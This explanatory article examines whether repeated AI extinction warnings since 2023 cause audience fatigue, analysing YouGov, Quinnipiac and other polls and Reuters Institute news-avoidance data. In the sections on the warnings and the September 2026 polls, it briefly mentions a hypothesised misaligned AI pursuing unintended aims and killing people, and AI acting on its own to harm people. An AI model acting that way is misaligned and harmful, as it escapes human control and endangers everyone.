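# Apocalypse fatigue and news avoidance as responses to AI extinction warnings

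## AI extinction warnings and the claim that audiences tire of them

Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners have repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Most of them want the warnings to produce a law, a treaty, a pause in development, or at least a public that takes the danger seriously. Some critics and some allies argue that the warnings now work against that aim, because people who keep hearing that the world may end lose interest or stop believing it. Commentators on climate change were calling this "apocalypse fatigue" by 2009, and AI campaigners now face the same worry.

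The claim that audiences tire of AI extinction warnings has practical consequences. A campaigner who accepts it will warn less often, or will talk about job losses instead. A legislator who accepts it may attribute a lack of letters from constituents to fatigue when they never believed the warning or never heard it.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The first large wave of AI extinction warnings came in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An open letter demanding a pause in AI development drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, issued its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence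 that listed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which most Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. The public therefore did not dismiss the idea, at least when pollsters asked about it.

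A quieter period followed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) said the scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" to a public familiar with the limits of the available tools. Later that year, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, a state AI safety bill that groups worried about extinction had supported.

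In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who had worked on AI risk for many years, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical examination of the book, traces its argument through three steps: an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster; superintelligence; and lethal misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people die as a result. The book came out a month after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and while talk of a financial bubble was growing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described the warners as "on the back foot" because of both developments. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world".

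That was only partly true. In February Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". By April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting a wave of viral videos about AI's dangers, while AI safety groups tried to recruit content creators. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

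Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (accounts differ by a day) and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger personally estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. By the following afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were calling the risk frightening and asking for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

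Researchers had given similar estimates before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced AI. Hinton had given 10% to 20% for years.

### The fatigue claim as a chain of causes

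In its strongest form, the claim is that people tire of AI extinction warnings because they hear the same kind of warning many times while nothing in their own lives changes. Some grow distressed, because the danger is total and they see no way to reduce it, and they protect themselves by avoiding the subject. Others grow bored because they learn nothing new from later warnings. They stop paying attention, and if forecast dates pass without a catastrophe, they stop believing the warnings too. On this account, fewer people then write to a legislator, join a campaign or vote on the issue, so politicians feel less pressure, and those who gave the warnings have made the action they wanted less likely.

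A true warning could tire its audience as quickly as a false one. Anyone who later gave a warning with better evidence would then be speaking to people who had already stopped listening. The claim therefore troubles both people who fear extinction and people who reject that fear.

Several writers make parts of the claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that "constant focus" on the end of the world has made matters worse when AI is already doing harm. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt holds that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down" in *2024*, a hostile review of that year's campaigning published by Techdirt. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want stronger rules, write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about existential risk have "not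 produced sustained mobilization". None of them establishes the whole claim. Weiss-Blatt attributes the fall to a political backlash, in which companies, academics and start-up founders organised against strict rules proposed by frightened legislators. The barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues list, such as people's reluctance to think about their own deaths, would operate even the first time someone heard the message.

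A general difficulty for the claim is that there are many good reasons for ignoring an extinction warning that have nothing to do with having heard it before. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development, mentions the technical difficulty of the subject and "normalcy bias", the tendency to carry on as usual even in a disaster. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blames the way people deliver the warnings. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction as if it were a fun fact, while another safety researcher had buried a similar estimate under dry qualifications. The public can also be indifferent to a warning without ever having been interested enough to tire of it. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), educated people in the nineteenth century knew the argument that coal would run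 out and take industrial civilisation with it, but the idea made almost no impression on the wider public.

Fatigue could likewise explain the lull of 2024 and 2025, but so could the disappointing products that Axios pointed to or the backlash against regulation that Weiss-Blatt described. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* gives another explanation, that the industry drowned out the warnings by promoting a more cheerful and more profitable picture of AI. If that is right, the public heard fewer warnings in those years, or heard them less clearly, and so lacked the exposure that fatigue requires. A drop in talk about extinction is therefore weak evidence of fatigue without evidence that the audience was still hearing the warnings when it turned away.

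### The opposing view, and September 2026

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, expected repetition to help. It said in the preamble that it wanted to "open up discussion" and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Private agreement is not enough for common knowledge, because scientists who worry about extinction will keep quiet as long as they expect their colleagues to laugh, even if most of those colleagues are worried too. A public list of signatures removes that expectation. Later statements reach people who missed the first and show that the signatories have not changed their minds.

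People usually call this process a shift in the Overton window, after Joseph Overton, the policy analyst who developed the idea in the 1990s. The window is the range of positions a person can take on an issue without political damage. It moves as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe, until others treat them as sensible. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applied the idea to Coxon's resignation. Before September 2026, the claim that AI could cause extinction had circulated among researchers and on specialist forums but had seldom reached the floor of the US Senate. Within about 48 hours of the post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell".

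Lichtenberg compared the response to Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with the response to earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's, in February 2026, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Someone who compared only the two earlier figures that spring could have read the decline as fatigue.

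Repetition did not necessarily open the window. Lichtenberg also points to timing. American opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon, unlike Hinton in 2023, was speaking to people who already resented the industry. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a similar view, writing that a fairly ordinary resignation had landed in "a very different environment". A third possibility is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, then repeat it and make it more plausible to others. An accident of timing on a social network can start a cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. In a cascade, repetition increases belief, which is the opposite of what the fatigue claim predicts.

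The surge is hard to reconcile with the idea that three years of warnings had permanently exhausted the public, but it does not rule out milder versions of the claim. X's view counts measure reach and do not separate people who had followed the debate since 2023 from people who were new to it. Many were probably newcomers, who could not have been tired of the subject. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed the panic to "millions" having discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. The comparison with Leike is also loose, because the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post concerns one company's priorities and does not mention extinction.

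### Five kinds of disengagement

People who speak of "disengagement" or "fatigue" often conflate five responses that have different causes and leave different evidence.

| Response | What the person does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the news | Deliberately keeps away from some or all news | The person's own report, or records of what they read and watch |
| Not attending | Comes across the warning and passes over it | Failure to recall it afterwards |
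| Not believing | Takes the warning in and judges it false or exaggerated | A low estimate of the danger when someone asks |
| Ranking the issue low | Accepts the danger but puts other problems first | A low place for AI when people choose among issues or name their own |
| Not acting | Does nothing about the danger, whatever they think of it | No letter, donation, protest or changed vote |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes someone who hears, while loading the dishwasher, that a senior researcher puts the odds of AI killing everyone at better than one in ten. They mention it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour they ask a chatbot to draft an email or explain something to their child. This person has not avoided the news and may believe every word. They did not act after hearing the warning once, so fatigue need not be the reason. Their chatbot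 use is also poor evidence of disbelief, because one customer giving it up would not change what the companies build.

The companies' own staff are a more extreme case, since few people can have heard the warnings more often. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction, and that the most senior employees are the most concerned. Nolan reports that, according to Marks, the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The staff still believe the warnings despite the repetition, and something other than boredom keeps the companies from holding back.

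Other combinations are just as possible. The technology critic Paris Marx has followed the extinction debate closely enough to write about it but, as Wennerberg notes, dismisses it as a "science fictional storyline". Residents who protest against a data centre are acting on AI, often with no thought of extinction. Someone who loses sleep over AI extinction might switch off the radio whenever it comes up but still pay a monthly subscription to a campaign. That person would look disengaged in a survey of news habits, despite supporting the campaign.

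Legislators can also respond to a minority that cares a great deal, or to their own alarm, while most of their voters do nothing. SmarterArticles summed up the public's response to September as "Nothing happened", which may be fair as a description of mass protest. But Senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers within days, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed a push for a legal "kill switch".

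Much of the evidence on the separate links comes from older research on other subjects. Studies of compassion fatigue examine whether sympathy, or willingness to help, weakens after repeated exposure to suffering. The sufferers are usually other people in the present, whereas an extinction warning concerns the listener's own future. Research on climate communication tests how people respond to different accounts of a slow, global danger, and can draw on decades of repeated warnings. Researchers on news avoidance ask people how often they deliberately avoid the news and why. They ask mostly about news in general, so someone tired of war coverage and someone tired of AI coverage can give the same answer.

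## Judging from polls whether the public is turning away

Opinion polls on AI itself are more direct evidence, because American pollsters have asked about AI and human extinction since April 2023. They are easy to misread, though, because people who report concern may still be fatigued, and concern may fall for reasons other than fatigue.

### What fatigue would look like in poll data

People who have tired of extinction warnings must once have been more interested or more worried than they are now. To detect that change, a pollster has to interview the same people at least twice (a panel survey) and record how many warnings each person hears. If the warnings are causing fatigue, concern should fall further among those who hear more of them. The pollster also has to rule out other causes, such as a disappointing AI product or a party leader's dismissal of the danger.

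Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in January and again in December, and that 300 of them see extinction warnings all the time while 700 seldom do.

| Group | People | Concerned in January | Concerned in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed | 300 | 180 (60%) | 150 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 700 | 280 (40%) | 322 (46%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 (46.0%) | 472 (47.2%) |

Thirty fewer of the heavily exposed people are concerned, just as the fatigue claim predicts. But 42 more of the others are concerned, perhaps because the warnings have only just reached them. The total therefore rises by 1.2 points, and a journalist who saw only the bottom row would report that concern was growing.

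It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame the warnings for any fall in total concern. If concern fell by five points both among people who heard many warnings and among people who heard few, the total would also fall by five points, but there would be no reason to blame the warnings.

Most pollsters interview different people each time, which introduces another error. Say that 60% of 300 heavily exposed people are concerned, and that a viral post then leads 100 more people, 40% of them concerned, to follow the subject. The next poll will find that 220 of 400 heavily exposed people, or 55%, are concerned. Concern in this group will appear to have dropped five points, although nobody has changed their mind.

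The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to the right design, although it had no question about extinction. It surveyed the same 1,241 American adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Opposition to new data centres in their own areas rose by about 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. After four more months of AI news, these people had become less indifferent, at least about data centres.

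Adding an extinction question to such a survey would be simple, but measuring exposure would be harder. By the summer only 5% of the sample had heard nothing about AI, so almost nobody could serve as an unexposed comparison group. People's own accounts of how much they had heard were also unstable. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean the two sets lined up perfectly. Some of this instability is real change and some is guesswork. If guesswork puts many people in the wrong exposure group, a real difference between the groups will look smaller than it is.

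### The YouGov series, 2023 to 2026

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Its respondents have signed up to answer surveys online.

| Fieldwork | Respondents (US) | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
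| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

YouGov (2023) first found that 46% of a very large sample were concerned about extinction by AI. It had asked them straight after two other questions, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about the open letter calling for a pause, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these questions had primed people to worry, so YouGov ran a second poll within days. It moved the pause question to the end and let respondents first say that extinction by AI was impossible, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the order of the questions cannot have mattered much.

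Concern then fell before rising again. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported YouGov's figure of 36% a year later. The figure was 37% in March 2025, according to YouGov (2025), and 43% by the end of June. YouGov (2026) found 45% in spring 2026.

Some of these movements are too small to interpret. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 poll, which makes the margin on a difference between two polls of that size about 5.4 points. The rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. The fall from 43% to 36% is probably real, and the rise from 37% to 43% is only just outside the margin. YouGov also changed its samples from all adults to adult citizens, and by 2025 it was weighting them by how people had voted in 2024. Those changes might move the result by a point or two, but they are unlikely to explain a fall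 of ten points and a recovery of nine.

The timing of the dip makes it weak evidence of fatigue. If the many warnings in 2023 pushed concern down, it should have begun to recover in the quieter months that followed. Instead, concern was lowest at the end of that quieter period, and it had recovered by June 2025, three months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. People may simply have thought less about the danger once it dropped out of the news, or they may have used the chatbots and found them unimpressive. A slower, lasting fatigue might have begun in 2023 and shown up only in 2024, but then concern should not have returned to its earlier level.

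Respondents who had stopped believing the warnings should appear among those "not at all concerned". That group grew from 17% in April 2023 to 23% in November, when the first wave of warnings was still recent, which is the best sign of short-term fatigue in the series. By April 2026 it had fallen to 16%, while the share who were unsure had risen from 13% to 18% since April 2023. Among those with an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

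These figures are strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim, that three years of warnings had exhausted the public's capacity to worry about extinction. They don't show how individuals' views changed, because YouGov drew a new sample each time.

Questions about AI in general give similar results. In the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The plateau could mean that the warnings had stopped persuading anyone new, though most people open to persuasion may already have been concerned by then. The mood has not become noticeably more weary either. In April 2026, YouGov let people choose any number of words for their feelings about AI, and 47% chose "concerned", 14%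 "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent". In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

### Movements that the average conceals

The invented panel showed how a steady average can hide a falling group, and something similar may have happened across age groups. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In April 2026, YouGov's figures were 43% and 44%. Concern had fallen 17 points among the young and risen 14 among the old, while the national figure barely moved.

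Young adults also hear more about AI. In the summer 2026 Annenberg survey, 57% of those under 30 had heard a lot or a great deal about it, compared with 28% of those 65 and over. So concern fell in the group that hears more about AI and rose in the group that hears less, as in the invented example.

The age comparisons call for caution, partly because the groups were small. The 2026 poll included only 282 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 and over, so the margin of error is roughly eight points for each. The earlier groups were also small, as they are in any poll of 1,000. The groups also contain different people, since about a quarter of the under-30s in 2026 were too young for the 2023 poll. But these newcomers cannot explain the whole fall. If concern among the other three quarters had stayed at 60%, the figure for the whole group would have been at least 45%, even if none of the newcomers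 were concerned. Unless the samples were badly off, some young adults did become less worried about extinction.

They may not have been tired of hearing about it. Over the same three years, Pew's measure of general concern about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, and the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young people had not lost interest in AI's dangers. They may have replaced one worry with another, or daily use of chatbots may have made the technology seem less deadly. To separate these explanations from fatigue, pollsters would have had to ask the same young people, both times, what they had heard specifically about extinction.

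Other comparisons suggest the opposite. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, when concern was at its lowest, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, against 36% of the whole sample. If knowing and hearing more about the subject simply wore people down, these groups should have been less concerned than everyone else. But a single poll can't separate that effect from others that may be present, since worried people may read more about AI, and people who tired of the subject would have stopped following it and perhaps stopped calling themselves knowledgeable.

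Political differences have also widened. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. These figures leave out moderates, so they don't give a national total, but a 19-point rise among liberals is very hard to describe as fatigue. Conservatives' concern stayed level. They may have heard fewer warnings, trusted them less, or followed President Trump, who dismissed the danger.

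### The polls of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September prompted a burst of polling. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a survey conducted for Politico by the research company Public First. Between 13 and 15 September, the company asked 2,064 adults online how great a risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

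Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. Asked what companies should do about powerful AI, 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted development to slow but not stop.

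Much of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% comes from the questions, so it does not show a surge in concern of that size. Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, while YouGov asked about AI ending the human race. More people can say they are concerned about a threat, since AI could threaten human survival without ending the human race. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split like the rest, its April figure would have been 54%.

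Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) described a Yahoo/YouGov survey that had already found this majority in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, since AI could kill people without being more intelligent than them, but the combination suggests that many respondents judged each statement separately and had no settled forecast.

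Naming a specific cause can also raise concern. In April 2023, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, and 46% about AI ending it. This is illogical, because "any cause" includes AI. The same pattern appeared in early 2026, when YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45% for AI that spring. Adding that 41% to the AI series would show a drop that never happened.

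Even when polls repeat the same question, the answers can be ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still say they are very concerned about it because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who expects it may feel resigned. If warnings made people more convinced but less upset, polls would show concern falling without any rise in disbelief.

The most informative September results are therefore those that can be compared with an earlier poll. Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. By the end of September 53% thought it would do more harm, little changed from March, so the month's alarm had not spread to people's view of AI in ordinary life. YouGov did find rising concern on broader questions about risk. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported its poll of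 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's British arm also found growing worry after that month's warnings, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. People in the second group have a reason to dismiss a warning the first time they hear it.

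By October pollsters were asking mostly about pace and control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. These answers don't show whether people had extinction in mind. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving lorries taking his job. The wording of the options also matters. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five, but that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in Pew's.

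### Concern and priority

People can be worried about extinction and still put other issues first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

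If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, about 2% did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Since 6% of voters put AI near the top, about 4% did so without thinking extinction likely, and must have been worried about something else. A rise in the share of voters who rank AI highly would therefore be weak evidence that extinction warnings were working, just as a low share is weak evidence that they have failed.

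"Don't care" is too strong a description of the 25%. A question that allows only two choices forces people to leave out things that matter to them, and a voter who worries about AI may worry more about rent and a sick parent. The results look very different when people can rate each goal separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate one goal highly without giving up another, so the 80% overstates commitment to AI policy, roughly as the 6% understates it.

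Fatigue could produce a gap between concern and priority, but the gap could equally have been there from the beginning, and a single poll cannot show which. In a YouGov survey of April 2023 on nine ways humanity might end, AI ranked fifth for concern, behind older and more familiar dangers. Two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked ahead of AI. This hints that the gap predates fatigue, because the open letter was then only a few weeks old and few people can have had time to grow tired of AI warnings. Extinction also trails other fears about AI itself. In April 2026, 18% of Americans were very concerned about it, compared with 45% about AI replacing jobs and 63% about deepfakes (convincing fake videos and recordings).

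Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. The Argument's poll gave this some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already arrived. Jain compared AI to abortion before 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision protecting abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the decision was overturned. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis for the same to happen with AI.

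People may rank extinction low because nothing has happened to them yet, or because they are tired of warnings. Fewer warnings should raise its ranking only in the second case. Pollsters could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same voters for their top two issues every few months, particularly if they also recorded which voters had lost work to AI and which had been following the extinction debate.

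### After the September peak

The voters in The Argument's poll answered three months before Coxon resigned, and attention clearly jumped afterwards. A week after the resignation, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity were "surging". Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, described Molly Kinder, a mother who read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school and stopped in the street. Such reports are good evidence that the warnings were reaching people outside the AI industry, but we can't tell from them how many people reacted like Kinder, or for how long.

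People often use search data to judge how long a burst of attention lasted, and they can easily mistake the end of a burst for fatigue. Google Trends, the most familiar source, sets the busiest moment in the chosen period at 100 and scales everything else to that, without publishing the number of searches. If two in every million searches concerned AI extinction in August, 40 in September and six in December, the index would read 5, 100 and 15. Someone who looked only at the last two numbers would see interest fall by 85%, although the subject's share of searches was still three times what it had been in August. People also stop searching once they have found an answer, so someone who looked up the odds of extinction in September may never search for them again, even if they have worried about them ever since.

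The September polls offer a better starting point for measuring any decline, if Quinnipiac and Public First ask similar samples the same questions again once the story has faded. A fall from 73% would be unsurprising, because the first poll was taken in the middle of the alarm. Fatigue would be a more plausible explanation if the figure dropped below its level before September, or if the next prominent warning affected people less than Coxon's did. YouGov's question is more useful than Quinnipiac's for comparison with levels before September, because YouGov has asked it since 2023.

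The midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor test of whether people acted on the warnings. Ortutay and Sanders reported a month beforehand that data centres had become a prominent issue in several major races. 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few Americans thought either party had an advantage on it. Democrats went on to win both houses of Congress, but voters frightened of extinction had no obvious party to reward for taking it seriously, and those who voted against a candidate over a data centre may have been concerned about their electricity bills.

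## Reading the figures on news avoidance

Polls about AI can't show whether people avoid news about it, because the pollster raises the subject. Surveys of news avoidance come closer. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, collects figures on avoidance for its annual Digital News Report. In 2026, 42% of people across 48 markets (mostly countries) said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. These figures cover news of every kind, and most of the rise came before the first large wave of AI extinction warnings, so they don't prove that the public has had enough of those warnings.

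### How the institute counts avoiders

The Reuters Institute asks about 2,000 people in each market, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" Respondents can say they avoid news often, sometimes, occasionally or never, and the headline figure combines "often" and "sometimes". YouGov runs the survey online, so it misses people without internet access.

Respondents decide for themselves what counts as avoiding. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change* defines avoidance as a stated intention or desire to cut down, change or control one's news consumption, and calls it "as much an attitude as a behaviour". Someone who reads a newspaper every morning but mutes all alerts after work can truthfully answer "often", and so can someone who hasn't watched a bulletin in years.

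The choice of cut-off also greatly affects the result. In 2025 the headline figure was 40%, but 68,542 of the 97,055 respondents, or about 71%, avoided the news at least occasionally. Journalists have published both kinds of figure. Bock (2025), in *Survey*, reported for the news agency dpa that 71% of adult internet users in Germany actively avoid the news, while Germany's figure on the institute's usual count was 37%. Comparing that 71% with the global 40% would make Germans seem unusually likely to avoid the news, although on the usual count they were slightly less likely than average to do so. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) reported 70% for Portugal but made clear that this included every frequency of avoidance.

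Even on the same measure, news avoidance in 2025 ranged from 11% in Japan and 21% in Taiwan to 60% or more in Greece, Croatia, Turkey and Bulgaria. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how readily people admit to avoiding the news. Very little of it can reflect AI extinction warnings, which have come mainly from researchers and companies in the United States and Britain.

### The rise since 2017

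| Year of report | Sometimes or often avoid the news |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 29% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 36% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 40% |
| 2026 | 42% |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from *News avoidance at record levels as four in ten ‘worn out’* (Tobitt, 2024), which reported a three-point rise in 2024.

The last figure in the table, 42%, is two points above the one published a year earlier, but the 2026 report's lead author, Jim Egan, called avoidance "basically unchanged" in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. With random samples of about 97,000 people in both years, the margin of error on the change would be less than half a point.

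A more likely explanation is that the two averages cover different sets of countries. The survey grew from nine markets in 2013 to 48 in 2025, so a fair trend has to leave out the countries that joined late. The 2024 figure has already shifted in this way. Tobitt gave it as 39% across 20 key markets, but a year later the institute said 2025's 40% tied with 2024 as the highest on record. If the institute has likewise recalculated the 2025 average, it may now be close to 42%. Or Egan may regard two points as too small a difference to matter. In either case, the table is weak evidence that avoidance rose between 2025 and 2026.

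Nine points of the 13-point rise in news avoidance since 2017 had occurred by the 2022 report, which came out months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI extinction warnings can't have caused that part of the rise. They could have contributed to the six points added since the survey of early 2023, but so could the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the cost of living and Donald Trump's return to the presidency. The 2026 survey took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, so it doesn't measure how people responded to the largest burst of warnings so far.

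News avoidance can jump within a single year. In 2026 it rose nine points in Norway, from 30%, and seven in Denmark, from 27%. With 2,000 respondents in each country, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about three points. Egan tentatively suggested that the stories in the news at the time might be responsible. In Ireland avoidance rose ten points to 44% in 2024, slipped to 41% in 2025 and reached almost half in 2026, according to Echo Live's *Trust in news declines in Ireland while avoidance hits record high*. The Irish figure should have climbed more steadily if repeated bad news were slowly wearing people out. Its ups and downs look more like a response to events each winter.

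### The reasons avoiders give

In 2025 the institute asked all respondents who avoided the news at least occasionally to choose as many reasons as they liked from a list.

| Reason | Share of avoiders | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| It has a negative effect on my mood | 39% | 28% |
| I am worn out by the amount of news | 31% | 22% |
| Too much coverage of conflict and war | 30% | 21% |
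| Too much coverage of politics | 29% | 20% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | 14% |
| It leads to arguments I'd rather avoid | 18% | 13% |
| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% | 13% |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% | 6% |

The last column is each share multiplied by 71%, the proportion of respondents who avoid the news at least occasionally. About 14% of everyone surveyed avoid it and cite powerlessness as a reason. This matters to anyone who warns about extinction, since few listeners can do much about what an AI company builds. But these respondents were talking about news in general.

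Being worn out by the amount of news is also different from being tired of one repeated message, since a person can feel swamped by a hundred stories in a day without having heard any of them before. Tobitt reported that 39% of people felt worn out by the amount of news in 2024, up from 28% in 2019. That question went to everybody, while the 2025 figure of 31% is the share of news avoiders who gave this reason, so the lower number does not show a fall.

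Age affects why people avoid the news more than whether they do. In 2025, 42% of people aged 18 to 24 sometimes or often avoided the news, compared with 37% of those aged 55 and over. Avoiders in both groups most often cited its effect on their mood. But 15% of the younger avoiders found news difficult to understand, three times the proportion among older avoiders, and 21% said it didn't seem relevant to them, compared with 16%. Younger people are also more likely to feel powerless over problems such as climate change and economic insecurity, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025). Fewer warnings would not help young people who avoid stories because they can't follow them.

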